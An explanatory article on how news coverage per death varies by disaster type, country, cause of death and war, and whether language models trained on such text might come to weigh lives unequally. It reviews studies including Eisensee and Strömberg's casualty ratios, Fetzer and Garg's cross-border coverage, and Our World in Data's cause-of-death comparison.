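# Media attention per death and what language models learn from it about the value of lives

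## Attention per death and the claim about language models

News media report some deaths far more heavily than others, depending on where people die, what kills them and how dramatic the event is. Disaster relief partly follows this coverage. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge collections of text that include the coverage, so they may pick up the imbalance and end up valuing some lives more than others. This hypothesis combines several claims, some of which could be true even if others are false.

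*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg 2007) begins with two storms in India. In May 1999, a storm reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day, a 15-year-old shot and wounded six classmates at a high school in suburban Atlanta, a month after the Columbine shooting. The American television networks covered the shooting extensively but did not report the storm. About a year earlier, another storm in India had killed 250 people and affected 40,000. The networks reported that storm, which came on a day with less breaking news. Two days later, the US ambassador, Richard Celeste, declared it a disaster, and its victims received American relief. He made no declaration for the 1999 storm, and its victims received no US government relief.

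The declaration mattered because the Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, usually the first US agency to respond, gave relief if and only if a senior US official had declared a disaster. At the time of the two storms, a declaration immediately released up to $25,000 and could lead to much more. In 2002 other US agencies spent four dollars for each dollar from the Office, and the largest American relief programme, which supplied food, required a declaration for some of its aid. The official criteria were that the disaster was too big for the community to cope with, that its representatives wanted help and that responding served the US interest, and they did not include television coverage.

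The death tolls don't explain why the deadlier storm got nothing, but the ambassador may have known about damage that the tolls don't reflect. Two storms are too few to settle the question. Eisensee and Strömberg use them as an illustration and base their argument on about 5,000 disasters.

### Two measures of unequal coverage

*Attention per death* is the amount of coverage a death or class of deaths receives, divided by the number of deaths. Coverage can be measured in minutes of airtime, articles or words, as long as the unit is the same throughout a comparison. For a class of deaths, the count must include people who died in events that nobody reported. American network news gave the 1999 storm no coverage, so its attention per death there was zero.

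The *casualty ratio* is how many times as many people must die in one kind of event as in another for the two to have the same chance of coverage (or relief). Eisensee and Strömberg calculate it from a regression, a fitted equation in which the chance of coverage rises with the logarithm of the number killed. The equation also controls for the number of people affected and the country, year and month, and has a separate constant for each type of disaster. If b is the coefficient on log deaths, c₁ and c₂ are the constants for two types of disaster, and k₁ and k₂ are the numbers killed, then with everything else equal the two have the same chance of coverage when b·ln(k₁) + c₁ = b·ln(k₂) + c₂. The casualty ratio is therefore k₂/k₁ = exp((c₁ − c₂)/b).

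These two quantities are easy to confuse, so here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose an earthquake that kills 100 people has a 30 percent chance of making the evening news, and a flood that kills 100 people has a 20 percent chance. Suppose also that ten times as many deaths adds ten percentage points to either chance, which is roughly what Eisensee and Strömberg estimate for real disasters. A flood then has to kill 1,000 people to reach the earthquake's 30 percent, so the casualty ratio is 10. Now suppose that ten disasters of each kind occur and the networks spend ten minutes on each one they report.

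| | Earthquakes killing 100 each | Floods killing 100 each | Floods killing 1,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disasters reported, out of ten | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Total airtime | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Total deaths | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Attention per death | 1.8 seconds | 1.2 seconds | 0.18 seconds |

The casualty ratio depends only on whether a story ran, so it stays at 10 in each of the following cases, even though attention per death changes. When the disasters are the same size, an earthquake death gets one and a half times the airtime of a flood death. If the floods kill 1,000 people each, an earthquake death gets ten times the airtime of a flood death. If the networks gave each reported earthquake forty minutes instead of ten, attention per earthquake death would quadruple.

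Casualty ratios are large because the chance of coverage rises slowly with the death toll. In the invented case, a gap of 30 percentage points would mean a ratio of 1,000. So the best-known figure from the real data, nearly 40,000 deaths in a food shortage for each death in a volcanic disaster, does not mean that each volcano victim got 40,000 times the airtime. Readers confuse the likelihood of coverage with the amount of coverage without noticing. Our World in Data's *Not all deaths are equal* (2017) correctly defines the ratio by the likelihood of coverage, but when it compares continents it refers to the deaths a disaster needs to "garner the same media attention".

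Neither measure explains why editors choose one story over another. One reason is *salience*, which is how much something stands out, whatever its size or importance. (Eisensee and Strömberg use the word more broadly, for how much a disaster matters to the American public, and they count its severity as part of that.) *Salience bias* is judging something to be more frequent or more important than it is because it stands out. These are two different mistakes, and a language model might make one without the other.

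### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn text into a probability for each possible next word. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the line "Mary had a little lamb" to show how a model learns. Given "Mary", the model assigns probabilities to the words that might follow. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next word, "had", more likely. It repeats this with "Mary had", and so on through an immense body of writing, called the *training text*.

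This stage produces a *base model*, which is trained only to predict text and can be surprisingly bad at conversation. CSET's *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Its base version might continue "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)", as if the question came from an exam paper. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant with a given manner and stated values. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring system rewards the good ones. The scoring system is often built from people's judgments of which of two answers is better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage takes most of the data and computing power, while post-training takes a great deal of human labour.

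News coverage affects the model mainly at the first stage. Suppose the training text contains a thousand articles about an earthquake and ten about a famine that killed as many people. The procedure then adjusts the parameters on the earthquake articles a hundred times as often. The base model may well assign "earthquake" a higher probability than "famine" in a sentence about mass death. This is correct as a prediction about writing, and becomes an error only when somebody reads the probability as a fact about how people die.

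The gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them is called *reporting bias*. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives the example that news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, even though motorcycle crashes may be more common. Reporting bias also occurs outside journalism. People seldom write down what everyone already knows, and *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) gives this as a reason why unusual events are overrepresented in text.

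Whose beliefs and values are in question depends on whether the model has been post-trained. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a base model learns to simulate many characters, because predicting a speech or a forum thread well requires a model of the person writing it. On their account, post-training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and it makes sense to ascribe beliefs and values to the Assistant in a way that may not make sense for the underlying network. A base model will produce different judgments about foreign deaths when it continues an aid worker's diary than when it continues a nationalist's speech. So "the value this model puts on a life" has a reasonably clear meaning for a post-trained assistant, but for a base model it has meaning only relative to the text the model is continuing.

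### The attention hypothesis

A *value weight* is how much one life counts against another in a person's or model's choices. Researchers can estimate it by having the person or model choose many times between saving people in one group and saving people in another. They often report the result as an *exchange rate*, the number of lives in one group that count as much as one life in the other. If a model is indifferent between saving three people in one country and two in another, the exchange rate is 1.5 lives in the first country to one in the second.

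The *attention hypothesis* is the claim that models give lives value weights in line with the attention per death in their training text. On a strict reading, the weights are proportional to attention. If training text followed the airtime in the table, the model would count an earthquake death as one and a half deaths in a flood of the same size. Someone who confused attention per death with the casualty ratio would expect ten instead, and might wrongly reject the hypothesis after finding the predicted value of one and a half. On a looser reading, the model only has to give more weight to the lives of groups whose deaths get more coverage, in the same order. Equal weights, or weights in the opposite order, would count against both readings.

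The hypothesis also claims that coverage causes the weights. Countries whose deaths get heavy coverage may differ from others in other ways, such as wealth or how much English their people write. Any of these differences could produce a match between coverage and weights, so the hypothesis needs evidence that coverage itself affects the weights.

The general worry predates the attention hypothesis. Bender and colleagues argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) that large datasets drawn from the internet overrepresent dominant viewpoints and carry biases that can harm marginalized people. Their argument is mostly about whose opinions the text contains, whereas the attention hypothesis is about how much text covers different people's deaths. The hypothesis could hold even if every article treated the dead with equal respect.

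There are at least three things a model could pick up from unequal coverage, and the attention hypothesis is about only one of them.

A model could mention some kinds of deaths more often than others. When asked for an example of a disaster, it might often name an earthquake and hardly ever a famine. Researchers can test for this by counting what the model brings up unprompted. The model needn't be wrong about the world to do this, since it might still give accurate death tolls for both kinds of disaster when asked.

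A language model could also have false beliefs about how often deaths occur. Researchers can test this by asking it for numbers and comparing them with mortality records. Heavy news coverage can cause such errors but doesn't always, because training text can also include encyclopedias and statistical tables, and one table may hold better information about causes of death than ten thousand news reports. False beliefs also don't imply unequal values. A person who thinks that tornadoes kill more people than asthma will want too much money spent on tornado shelters even if they believe that every death matters equally.

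Evidence that a model gives lives unequal weight has to come from choices that its beliefs about frequency can't explain. Suppose a model prefers to fund earthquake protection for one town over flood protection for another of the same size. It may value potential earthquake victims more, or it may overestimate the chance of an earthquake. If the question instead specifies that one option certainly saves 100 people from an earthquake and the other certainly saves 100 people from a flood, an overestimated chance can't explain the preference. A consistent preference would then show that the weights are unequal, but not that media coverage caused them. The model could have learned them from moral arguments in its training text or from post-training.

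There are several steps between a death and a language model's choice. Some deaths get more coverage than others, and coverage influences relief, as it seems to have done for the two storms. That influence works entirely through people, so it applies to models only by analogy. An ambassador's response to the evening news is not evidence that a language model will respond to an archive of it.

Attention per death can also change between news coverage and training text. Old television broadcasts are not text, and news is only one kind of writing. Developers also filter what they collect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists removing duplicates and improving the balance of topics and sources among the usual steps, so an agency report that five hundred newspapers reprinted might count only once. The hypothesis refers to attention per death in the training text, which could therefore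 differ a good deal from attention per death in the news.

The route continues from training text to what a model believes about who dies and how. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026), for instance, examines whether uneven media attention affects how models reason about wars. The last step is from beliefs to choices, and only this step involves value weights. A model that weights lives equally could still send help to the wrong place because it had the death rates wrong. Better statistics should fix that error, but they won't correct unequal weights.

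## News coverage of disasters by place and type

The best-known figures on unequal disaster coverage come from American television. Eisensee and Strömberg took their disasters from EM-DAT, a database maintained by a research centre at the Université Catholique de Louvain in Belgium. An event qualifies if at least ten people reportedly died, at least a hundred were injured, homeless or otherwise in need, or there was a state of emergency or a call for international help. Eisensee and Strömberg left out wars and technological accidents such as plane crashes, and kept only countries that had suffered more than one disaster and had received American relief at least once. That left 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002.

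The coverage data come from the Vanderbilt Television News Archive, which holds headlines and abstracts of more than 30,000 evening broadcasts by ABC, CBS, NBC and, from October 1995, CNN. A disaster counted as covered if a story's headline or abstract named both the country and the type of disaster, and the story aired between two days before the disaster and forty days after it. The searches excluded "Quaker" from matches for "quake", "cease-fire" from matches for "fire", and stories about basketball from matches for "Jordan".

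By this test the networks covered roughly one disaster in ten (12 percent in the summary statistics). Of the disasters that made the news, 85 percent did so on only one day. Coverage also depended partly on luck. A disaster was about five percentage points less likely to make the news during the Olympics, and about seven points more likely if the networks had just reported a disaster of the same type on another continent.

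### Coverage by type and continent

In the table below, the adjusted gap is how many percentage points lower news coverage is for a type of disaster than for volcanic disasters, comparing disasters with the same numbers of people killed and affected in the same country, year and month. The casualty ratio is also relative to volcanic disasters.

| Type | Disasters | Average deaths | Share in the news | Adjusted gap (points) | Casualty ratio |
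|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 102 | 853 | 30% | 0 | 1 |
| Earthquake | 559 | 1,522 | 33% | 5 | 2 |
| Fire | 129 | 19 | 14% | 15 | 12 |
| Storm | 1,175 | 646 | 14% | 34 | 280 |
| Flood | 1,675 | 170 | 9% | 39 | 674 |
| Landslide | 310 | 84 | 7% | 41 | 882 |
| Epidemic | 737 | 249 | 2% | 45 | 1,696 |
| Drought | 326 | 18,657 | 4% | 47 | 2,395 |
| Cold wave | 114 | 103 | 6% | 49 | 3,150 |
| Food shortage | 38 | 4,293 | 3% | 64 | 38,920 |

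The average drought killed almost a thousand times as many people as the average fire, but the networks were less than a third as likely to report it. The gaps in coverage between types of disaster widen after adjusting for size. Volcanic disasters were 27 percentage points more likely than food shortages to be reported before the adjustment, and 64 points more likely after it.

The figures for continents work the same way. They compare each continent with Europe, and the regression controls for the type of disaster, among other things.

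| Continent | Share in the news | Adjusted gap (points) | Casualty ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 18% | 0 | 1 |
| South and Central America | 18% | 6 | 3 |
| Asia | 13% | 21 | 43 |
| Africa | 4% | 21 | 45 |
| Pacific | 3% | 25 | 91 |

The networks were three times as likely to report a disaster in Asia as one in Africa, but this difference disappears after adjusting for disaster type, because Africa has more droughts and food shortages, which the networks seldom reported anywhere. The gap between Africa and Europe remains after adjustment. According to the published estimate, a disaster in Africa has to kill 45 times as many people as one in Europe to have the same chance of coverage.

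### Why the ratios are so large

The casualty ratio is exp(d/b), where d is the difference in the chance of coverage between two kinds of disaster with equal death tolls, and b is the increase in that chance for each unit of log deaths.

If a tenfold increase in deaths raises the chance of coverage by s percentage points, then a gap of d points in the chance of coverage is equivalent to a death ratio of 10 to the power d/s. Each additional s points in the gap multiplies this ratio by ten.

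Eisensee and Strömberg give a rough slope of ten points per tenfold rise in deaths. At that slope, the published ratios imply a gap of 17 points between Africa and Europe and 46 points between food shortages and volcanic disasters. The tables show gaps of 21 and 64 points. The figures differ because ten is a loose rounding. For the 2,926 disasters with complete figures on people killed and affected, the coefficient is 0.0605 per unit of log deaths, or 14 points per tenfold rise. With that coefficient, a 64-point gap corresponds to a ratio of exp(0.64/0.0605), or about 39,000, in line with the published ratio. The continent ratios fit a slope of about 13 points.

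That rounding matters because the rounded number is part of an exponent. If the gap stayed at 64 points and the slope were exactly ten, the ratio would be 2.5 million. If the gap stayed the same but the networks had been twice as responsive to deaths, the ratio would be about 200. The enormous figure for food shortages therefore depends as much on how little the death toll affected the networks' coverage as on how much they preferred volcanoes. A gap of 64 points is large, but even a gap of 21 points produces a ratio of 45.

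### How far to trust the ratios

The figure of 38,920 is uncertain because the data contain only 38 food shortages, and the networks covered 3 percent of them, or about one. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that food shortages are 59 percentage points less likely to be covered than earthquakes of equal size, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Even with the slope held fixed, that margin puts the casualty ratio between food shortages and earthquakes anywhere from about 700 to about 440,000.

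The ratio also extrapolates far beyond the data. The average volcanic disaster killed 853 people, so a food shortage would have to kill 33 million to have the same chance of coverage, but the deadliest disaster in the sample killed 1.3 million. Eisensee and Strömberg fitted their straight line to disasters of the sizes that occurred, so it is no basis for concluding that American networks would probably ignore a famine with twenty million dead.

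Some of the gap may come from the counting method. A forty-day window suits an earthquake, which happens at a known minute, much better than a drought, which may become news only after months of failed rain. The search could also miss relevant stories. If EM-DAT listed a disaster as a drought, a story had to contain the word "drought", so a report about famine in the same country at the same time might not count. Both problems would make slow disasters look less newsworthy than they were. They probably can't account for a gap of 47 or 64 points, but they are a reason to trust comparisons between sudden disasters more, such as the ratio of 674 between floods and volcanic disasters.

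The continent figures are more reliable. The same calculation gives a ratio between Africa and Europe of about 11 to about 190, a wide range, but even the low end is a big difference. "Europe" probably doesn't cover the whole continent, though, because the sample includes only countries that had received American disaster relief, which likely leaves out much of the rich north-west.

That may be why the numbers in the paper's introduction differ from those in its tables. The introduction compares Africa with *Eastern* Europe and puts the ratio at 40. It also matches one volcano death with 40,000 drought deaths, although the table gives 2,395 for droughts and 38,920 for food shortages. People who quote the paper often use the introduction's drought figure, which is about 17 times the table's.

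### Foreign disasters in the world's press

The evidence above covers only one country's television and ends in 2002. In *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters*, Fetzer and Garg (2025) studied 135 million articles in 44 languages, published by 466 news sources in 123 countries from 2016 to 2023. The articles came from the Europe Media Monitor, a European Commission system that collects online news, and the disaster data came from EM-DAT. They used at most five sources per country because the Monitor collects European outlets much more thoroughly than others.

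For each disaster, instead of recording a yes or no, they compared the number of articles a foreign source published about the stricken country in the first three days with the number it published in the surrounding days. Their main count includes articles on any subject, but a narrower count of articles about disasters produced the same pattern.

Foreign coverage of the affected country rose by an average of 7.4 percent after earthquakes, 2.9 percent after technological accidents such as transport crashes, 2.1 percent after wildfires and 1.3 percent after storms. Fetzer and Garg found no reliable rise after floods, droughts or extreme temperatures. This order is close to the one in the American data and was broadly the same across reporting countries, so the greater coverage of earthquakes is not specific to American television.

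A three-day window misses even more of the coverage of a drought than a forty-day one. Fetzer and Garg also tried a window of a week on either side and found the same pattern, but a drought can last for years. The result for floods is more informative because floods usually arrive quickly and have a clear date. Even so, they had no reliable effect on coverage in the foreign press.

Coverage rose with the death toll in the media of most countries, most steeply where the media normally gave foreign disasters the least attention. It jumped once a disaster had killed more than about 20 people. This fits poorly with the casualty ratio, exp(d/b), which assumes that going from 5 deaths to 50 adds as much to the chance of coverage as going from 500 to 5,000. If editors respond to a threshold, no single ratio holds for disasters of every size.

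Fetzer and Garg examine how the connection between two countries affects how much the media in one cover deaths in the other. They predicted coverage of hypothetical storms with a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. In the German media, a storm that kills 100 people in Bangladesh would raise coverage about as much as one that kills 43 in Italy or 62 in Mexico. In the Indian media, a storm that kills 45 people in Bangladesh would have the same effect as one that kills 100 in Italy or Mexico.

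These numbers aren't comparable with the ratio of 45, though they look very mild next to it. Fetzer and Garg compare disasters that produce equal *percentage* rises over the normal level of coverage, and normal levels differ between countries. Suppose German outlets usually publish ten times as many articles about Italy as about Bangladesh. The same percentage rise would then mean about ten times as many extra articles about Italy. Since the storm in Italy would have killed 43 people rather than 100, its extra coverage per death would be more than twenty times as great. The factor of ten is invented, but some such difference surely exists, and Fetzer and Garg's method removes it on purpose.

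Of the connections between countries studied, two most strengthened the effect of deaths on coverage: the number of Facebook friendships between the countries (relative to their numbers of users) and the genetic similarity of their populations. Trade, colonial history, religion and language mattered much less. According to the University of Bonn's *Droughts and Floods Attract Little Media Attention* (2026), Fetzer regards genetic similarity as a trace of old personal ties, such as those left by Irish emigration to America, and not as a cause in itself. These patterns are averages, and coverage of individual disasters varies widely around them. A disaster's type, length and death toll explained about 12 percent of the variation in coverage, and adding the connections between countries raised this to 19 percent.

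The study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026 under a new title and kept its main findings. Accounts differ on how many disasters it covers. The University of Warwick's *Research finds that global media distorts coverage of climate disasters* (2026) gives 3,769, as in the preprint, while Fetzer's statement from Bonn gives "over 2,600".

*Understanding News Geography and Major Determinants of Global News Coverage of Disasters* (2014), an earlier worldwide study, also found strong regionalism in coverage, meaning that the places covered depended on who was reporting. It used data from GDELT, a project that monitors news in over 100 languages. Deaths again predicted wider coverage, but events involving kidnapping made the news in more countries than events involving killing.

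### Place or wealth

The study closest to a repeat of the American one is *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which uses online news from the first half of 2020. Cai and colleagues searched about 42 million articles in English, Spanish and French for reports of 188 natural disasters and 282 terrorist attacks. They picked out candidate articles with a keyword search, then gave a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, the title and first three sentences of each one and asked whether the text was about, for example, a recent storm in India.

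They also tested Eisensee and Strömberg's keywords on the English articles, with human readers as the judges. Searching titles alone found 48 percent of the relevant articles on average, and searching the first three sentences as well found 78 percent. The new method found 95 percent. For one event, only about a fifth of the articles that the old keywords picked out were about it. This is a reason for caution about keyword searches, but it doesn't invalidate the American findings. Eisensee and Strömberg searched short abstracts of television stories, not web articles, and needed to find only one story per disaster, so missing half the stories about a big earthquake would have changed nothing. False matches are more of a worry, since a single one could make an ignored disaster count as covered.

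Cai and colleagues then calculated the average number of articles per event in each of 128 countries and tested 47 possible predictors, including distance, trade, shared languages and democracy. In the American media, the number of deaths was the strongest predictor of how much coverage a country's disasters received. National income (GDP) was also significant. Being in Africa or Europe was not, although disasters in Oceania and North America received extra coverage. Cai and colleagues conclude that GDP rather than geography explains why African disasters get less coverage.

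This finding is mostly compatible with the ratio of 45. Eisensee and Strömberg didn't include national income in their regression, so their Africa gap contains whatever effect poverty has on coverage. Cai and colleagues separated the effects of income and continent, and found no clear sign of a further penalty for being African. Deaths in poor countries still receive less coverage than deaths in rich ones. They estimate that a disaster in Nigeria needs ten times as many deaths as one in Russia to get the same amount of American coverage, and a terrorist attack needs 21 times as many. The attention hypothesis is about how much text each group's deaths receive, so it makes little difference to it whether Nigeria gets less coverage because of its continent or its income. The distinction does matter when predicting coverage of a rich African country or a poor European one.

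The finding of no Africa effect is also uncertain, because with only 188 disasters in six months, a real difference between continents could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Cai and colleagues also warn that the period was unusual because COVID-19 was filling the news. Their other results are less even across continents than the American ones. In English-language media across ten countries, and in Spanish-language media, disasters in Europe received significantly more coverage after the same adjustments, while those in Africa did not. The study does not test the most extreme American ratios, because it includes no droughts, food shortages or epidemics.

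Wealth also predicts disaster coverage in British newspapers. Kong and Purves mapped the place names in five British newspapers' reports of climate disasters from 2000 to 2023, as described in the University of Zurich's *The hidden geography of climate news*. A country's wealth and its trade with the United Kingdom predicted coverage better than the number of disasters it had suffered. The findings on trade conflict, however. Trade had little effect in Fetzer and Garg's results, and in Cai and colleagues' results it significantly predicted coverage of terrorist attacks in all three languages but not of natural disasters. Kong and Purves counted coverage per country, while Fetzer and Garg counted rises above normal coverage, which may explain the difference between their results. If trade raises a country's everyday coverage, it would affect the first measure but not the second.

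### Articles per death

Cai and colleagues counted articles, so attention per death can be calculated directly from their data. Six of the ten disasters with the most coverage have a recorded death toll.

| Disaster (2020) | Articles | Deaths | Articles per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taal volcano, Philippines | 2,617 | 1 | 2,617 |
| Earthquake, Puerto Rico | 1,690 | 2 | 845 |
| Storm Gloria, Spain | 1,046 | 4 | 262 |
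| Cyclone Amphan, Bangladesh | 1,437 | 26 | 55 |
| Cyclone Amphan, India | 2,723 | 90 | 30 |
| Elazığ earthquake, Turkey | 1,100 | 41 | 27 |

The table shows extreme cases. Half of the disasters and attacks in the study had 13 English articles or fewer, and some had none in any language. The top rows differ from the bottom ones mainly in the number of deaths, not in the country's wealth. The Taal eruption, for example, made headlines around the world and killed one person. Articles increase with deaths, but far less than proportionally, so attention per death tends to fall as disasters get deadlier. The pattern holds even within a single cyclone, which had more articles about India in total but nearly twice as many per death about Bangladesh.

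Comparisons between groups can therefore easily mislead. If one country's disasters are mostly small and another's mostly large, the first will get more attention per death even if editors treat the two countries identically. A fair comparison needs disasters of similar size, and the regressions are meant to provide one.

### Home and abroad

Nearly all of this evidence is about foreign disasters. Eisensee and Strömberg studied only disasters outside the United States, and Fetzer and Garg removed every source's coverage of its own country. The best evidence here on how coverage differs between home and abroad is much older. Singer and Endreny (1994), in *Reporting on Risk*, summarised a study of fifteen American newspapers, magazines and television programmes over four months of 1984, and of a subset of those outlets over four weeks of 1960. They identified 3,828 stories about hazards of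 all kinds and analysed 1,275 of them in detail.

They had expected countries close to the United States, in distance or culture, to receive more coverage than their hazards warranted, but they found a strong bias towards the United States itself and no consistent bias among other parts of the world. In *Media Coverage of Disasters*, Singer, Endreny and Glassman (1991) had already reported the same result for natural disasters, using coverage from the same two years, and found that both the death toll and the location affected the amount of coverage.

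Five months is too short a period for a fair comparison between this result and the American television data, which show wide gaps between continents. At the rate in Eisensee and Strömberg's data, about sixty natural disasters would have happened worldwide in those months, and the networks would have reported six or seven. Even with newspapers added, that is far too few to reveal a steady preference among five continents. There were enough American stories, however, to show the home bias.

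Studies of coverage also depend on counts of disasters, which are probably least reliable in the places with the least news. EM-DAT gives priority to official figures but also uses other sources, including a news agency, and Fetzer and Garg acknowledge that it may miss smaller disasters and those in under-represented regions. *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands* (2026), a study of landslides in German-language news, partly avoids this problem by comparing coverage both with EM-DAT and with a model that predicts how often landslides should occur in each country. It finds preliminary signs that the news favours some countries and overlooks others. A landslide that no reporter or official recorded can't appear in a casualty ratio. If unrecorded deaths are common in poor countries, attention per death there is lower than these studies suggest.

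## News coverage of illness, violence and war

Natural disasters cause a small share of the world's deaths. Most people die of illness, which seldom makes headlines. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares what Americans died of in 2023 with the causes of death that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Fox News website covered that year.

The comparison covers 15 causes, which together accounted for 76 percent of American deaths. Twelve are the leading causes of death: heart disease, cancer, accidents, stroke, chronic lower respiratory disease, Alzheimer's disease, diabetes, kidney disease, liver disease, COVID-19, suicide, and influenza and pneumonia. The other three are drug overdoses, homicide and terrorism, which are on the list because the media cover them heavily.

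The article counts come from Media Cloud, an open database of online news. Acisu (2025) explains the counting rules in a methodology document. To count toward a cause of death, an article had to contain at least one keyword for that cause and a pair of related words within 1,000 words of each other. The second rule filters out passing mentions, such as the cause of death in an obituary. The search for strokes also excluded articles that mentioned golf.

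Heart disease and cancer caused 56 percent of the deaths and got 7 percent of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism together got more than half of it.

### Attention per death by cause

Dividing a cause's share of coverage by its share of deaths gives its attention per death, relative to the average for all 15 causes. Our World in Data publishes this ratio for the New York Times. The table's coverage shares for homicide and terrorism were calculated from these ratios.

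| Cause | Share of deaths | Share of coverage | Attention per death (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 29% | 2.8% | 0.1 |
| Cancer | 27% | 4.1% | 0.15 |
| Accidents | 7.8% | 9.7% | 1.2 |
| Homicide | under 1% | about 40% | 43 |
| Terrorism | 0.0007% | 12% | 18,240 |

A homicide therefore got about 450 times as much attention as a death from heart disease. If the Times had published 10,000 articles on these causes that year (an invented total), it would have run one for every 2,400 deaths from heart disease, one for every five or six homicides, and 78 for every death from terrorism.

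The terrorism figure is the least reliable of these because it divides coverage of terrorism anywhere by the 16 deaths in the United States alone. Acisu counted articles about terrorism in foreign conflicts, the keywords included "terrorist" and "hostage", and Hamas attacked Israel in 2023. Adding the roughly 1,200 people who died in that attack would lower the ratio from 18,240 to about 240. That is still more than five times the ratio for homicide, but counting deaths from attacks in other countries would lower it further.

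The homicide figure may be too high for a similar reason. An article was counted if it contained "killing" and had "violence" and "kill" within 1,000 words of each other, so a war report or a review of a crime drama could easily be included. The illness counts also include articles that need not mention anybody dying, such as one about insulin prices, which counted towards diabetes, or one about air quality, which counted towards respiratory disease. The gap in coverage of actual deaths from illness and violence could therefore be wider or narrower than the table suggests. The method also gives a short brief the same weight as a long investigation, even though the longer article gives a language model more words to learn from.

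As a check, Acisu also counted articles that mentioned a cause of death only once. This often at least doubled the totals, and it raised the share for COVID-19 most, since many articles mention the pandemic in passing. Repeating the search in more than 200 American outlets gave somewhat more coverage of cancer and COVID-19 and slightly less of terrorism, but the overall pattern was the same. Acisu also compared the coverage with worldwide deaths in 2021. Malaria and tuberculosis got almost no coverage, and homicide and terrorism were overrepresented even during a pandemic.

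The three outlets differed little. Fox News wrote somewhat more about homicide and the New York Times somewhat more about terrorism, but each one's coverage resembled the other's far more than it resembled the mortality statistics. Training a model on both left-leaning and right-leaning news would therefore do little to correct this imbalance.

Our World in Data's explanation for why murder gets more news coverage than heart disease has little to do with politics. Heart disease kills nearly 2,000 Americans every day, so the headline would be the same each day. Each murder involves particular people and has its own story, which readers click on.

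### Earlier counts and a century of newspapers

Combs and Slovic (1979) examined six months of two American newspapers from 1975, the *Register-Guard* and the *Standard-Times*, and counted the articles about each cause of death, the deaths reported and the area of print. *Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers* (Casolino, 2020) summarises their results as showing that the papers under-reported every form of disease and over-reported violent and catastrophic deaths. Our World in Data's first article on the subject used a student study of coverage from 1999 to 2016. Its 2025 article also cites Isch (2025), who found that changes in death rates account for only a tiny fraction of changes in coverage.

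Casolino's own study is much larger. It covers about 42 million items, some from the 1850s, in the online archives of the New York Times and three Italian dailies. Casolino searched for "killed" and its Italian counterpart *morti*, and used software to extract the number of dead and the location. About 67,500 articles gave both.

The number of articles that report k deaths follows a power law, N(k) = A·k^(−γ), with γ between 1.42 and 1.61 depending on the newspaper. In the New York Times, γ is 1.44, so articles reporting 10 deaths are about 28 times as common as articles reporting 100. For foreign events with two to ten deaths, all four papers published about half as many articles as the trend for larger events predicts. For domestic events of the same size, the New York Times was within 4 percent of the prediction, and the Italian papers published more than predicted. The shortage of articles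 about small foreign events grew with distance, about five times as steeply in the Italian papers as in the American one. Fetzer and Garg similarly found that foreign coverage jumped once a disaster had killed about 20 people.

However, Casolino had no independent record of which events occurred, so the articles are "missing" only relative to a fitted curve. The exponent γ also combines how quickly events become rarer as they get deadlier with how much more readily editors print the deadlier ones. Casolino can't separate these two effects using the archives alone, and so can't calculate attention per death.

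Italian has separate words for a dead man (*morto*) and a dead woman (*morta*), which allows a rough comparison of the attention each sex received. About 30 percent of the reports of single deaths concerned women, while Italian accident rates from 2005 suggest that women make up about 35 percent of the victims. On that estimate, a woman's death got about four-fifths as much attention as a man's, though one year's accident rates are a poor proxy for more than a century of violent deaths.

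The archives also contain evidence of censorship. Italy's Fascist government told newspapers to shorten crime reports and ignore suicides. In the *Corriere della Sera*, domestic events made up 56 percent of the death reports with a known location in 1922, 12 percent in 1936 and 60 percent in 1946. Casolino interpolated between 1922 and 1946 to estimate that the *Corriere* and *La Stampa* each left out nearly 3,000 articles about domestic events with at least two deaths.

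The paper's abstract says that about 75 percent of domestic deaths and suicides went unreported. But in the underlying calculation for domestic deaths, the missing articles equal 75 percent of the printed ones, which would mean that about 43 percent went unreported. For suicides in the *Corriere*, there were 2.8 missing articles for each printed one, so the missing share is about three-quarters. On either figure, these deaths got little attention for reasons unrelated to what editors or readers found interesting.

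### Civilian deaths in different wars

Attention per death varies widely between wars. Reuters Institute's *Why some wars don't make headlines* reports research by Chloe Yarnell that found a median of more than 1,600 news articles per civilian death in conflicts in high-income countries and 17 in low-income countries. Vision of Humanity's *Unequal attention* reports about 870 articles per civilian death in wars between states, about 37 in civil wars, and about 18 in civil wars that foreign states had joined.

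Few civilians die in conflicts in rich countries, so part of the gap between rich and poor countries probably comes from small death tolls, as with the Taal eruption. Articles about a war are also not always about its victims. *Casualties get scant attention in wartime news*, from the University of Illinois News Bureau, describes a study of New York Times reporting on five American wars, from the First World War to Iraq, which found that even American casualties got little attention.

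A comparison of American cable news coverage of Ukraine and Gaza relates coverage more directly to deaths, by counting references to child victims on CNN and MSNBC during the first 100 days of each war. According to The Nation, the networks made 4,223 such references for Ukraine, where 262 children had died, and 3,632 for Gaza, where more than 10,000 had. Common Dreams reports that this amounts to 16.1 mentions per child killed in Ukraine and 0.36 per child killed in Gaza. The rate for Ukraine was about 45 times as high.

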